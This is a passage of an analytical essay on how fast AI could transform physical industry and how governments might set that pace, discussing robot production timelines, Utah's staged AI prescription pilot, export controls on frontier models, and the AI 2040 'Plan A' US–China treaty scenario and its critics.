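Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots. The growth rates of wartime tanks and fighters would imply a somewhat shorter time. He worries most about repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying. He also thinks AIs may lack tacit knowledge. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might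 need decades to restart the factories.

### Why they might not

Cotra has two answers to the problem of tacit knowledge. She expects AI companies to have trained their systems on the work of chip technicians, because automating it is profitable. If they haven't, the AIs may be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She thinks software holds humanoid robots back more than their bodies do, so better AI would remove much of the delay. She also thinks superintelligent systems could avoid the need for robot factories by directing laboratory research and developing tiny machines that copy themselves.

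Both believe AI could direct physical work long before robots can do all of it. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. But he doubts people would accept it. If he is right, the obstacle during that period would be their refusal rather than a lack of technology.

*AI 2027* makes a stronger claim, that wartime speeds are a minimum once superintelligence directs the work. The formula shows what this requires. Suppose that better management makes some of the work at a plant like Willow Run ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the faster part originally took *x* months, cutting the total from 36 months to 12 requires

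*x*/10 + (36 − *x*) = 12

so *x* is about 27. Three-quarters of the time at Willow Run would have to have gone on things that management could speed up tenfold. Ford did lose months to design changes and avoidable mistakes, but nobody has shown that it lost that many. A superintelligent manager with the same money and public support should at least match the wartime pace, but the record gives little reason to expect it to be three times as fast.

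*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that if free robots and AIs did every job, only physical constraints would limit growth. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) says that almost nobody tries to work out how tight those constraints are for particular technologies. It quotes Cotra's prediction that a civilization of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs could far surpass human experts very quickly, but the time needed to build such a spacecraft also depends on how hard it is to build. In the formula's terms, forecasters have argued a lot about *s* for research and very little about *d* for everything else.

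Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating how long they would need. It knows of only one public example, a study by Binder of a simple solar power system that plentiful robots could build. He found that it could double in size within weeks.

This kind of analysis has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation showed only that spaceflight was possible, but a forecast of fast change also needs a date.

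### Two paces chosen in 2026

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the rules. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. The stages depend on the number of patients rather than the date, so a popular service will get through them sooner.

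Utah could have chosen other numbers, but statistics determine how much reviewers can learn from a given number of patients. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in a thousand, reviewers would have a 61 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no such mistake in the first 500. They would need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Officials choose how much certainty to demand, and that choice sets a minimum amount of evidence, which takes time to collect. The FDA's two-month wait to check for side effects of the COVID-19 vaccines was likewise partly a choice and partly a limit.

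In the other case, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could use them again from 1 July. The models already existed, so the government's decision caused the whole nineteen-day delay, which was not designed to gather such evidence. A presidential order in June had asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, while disclaiming any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

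Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restricting leading companies can gain much time, because they think openly available models are at most a few months behind those companies' models. A government can easily delay its own companies' releases, but it needs other governments' help to slow the technology's spread.

### *AI 2040* and a pace set by treaty

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes that kind of help. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, wrote it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it.

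Scott Alexander describes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, move them to licensed data centers and let each other's auditors inspect what the chips are doing. They then raise a shared limit on AI ability in stages and pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts. They plan to use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

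The governments also limit growth in the physical economy. They confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*. Companies need a tradable permit for each robot. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and strong demand raises the price of a permit to about $200,000, twice what a humanoid robot cost when Todd made his estimates.

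Rodriguez and Cox (2026) instead describe a cap of one doubling a year in their introduction to a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. That cap may apply to a later period, since computing power in the scenario no more than doubles each year from 2034.

Even the limited pace would be very fast. Fourfold growth is faster than the wartime surge in American fighters and almost as fast as the surge in tanks. In the scenario, American output grows by more than 80 percent a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than the AIs' speed would suggest, because people will still think at their present speed, though AI assistants will help them keep up. That limit would exist with or without the treaty.

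Alexander also explains why the governments don't go more slowly. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and this one might collapse before anyone makes superintelligence safe. A country could use hidden chips to build a dangerous AI, though the forecasters think that would take more than a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let small groups train such an AI on modest equipment. The two governments can therefore choose their pace only within limits.

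To enforce the deal, each country puts its new data centers where its rival could easily seize or destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them permission. If either side cheats, both expect to lose their computing power.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the deal would make its own collapse more dangerous. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The scenario's forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase would make a runaway race to superintelligence about five times faster. The race would therefore be 25 times faster (5²) than without the deal if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster (5⁴) if it failed in 2040. A race that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks in 2033 and in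 less than a day in 2040.

Davidson also doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice its own data centers to destroy the American ones. To stop the Americans from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and expect to lose its own. This seems a strong objection, because the scenario depends on leaders being willing to destroy much of their own economy. Davidson leans toward freezing chip production first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could build more data centers later, but they would find it very hard to give up ones they already had.

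Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, collected other reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. The writer Ramez Naam accepted that its authors want to prevent authoritarian rule but called their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Several people doubted that China would agree to stay behind or that the United States would give up its lead. Another could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, and the American votes against local data centers that November make his doubt more credible. Mowshowitz, like Aschenbrenner, points to the sudden lockdowns and relief spending of 2020. But each government could take those measures alone, while a treaty requires both sides to change their minds at about the same time.

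The scenario's authors are not confident either, and give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, someone who appears to be one of them estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the deal would collapse or badly weaken before 2040. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 2.5 to 10 percent that a deal is made and holds until 2040.

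If such a deal did last, the cap would limit a robot maker much as a shortage of gearboxes would, because no company could lift it, even though two governments had chosen it. Without a deal, no company could slow the pace alone, because its customers could go to faster rivals. American carmakers were in a similar position in 1941, until Washington ordered all of them to stop making civilian cars.
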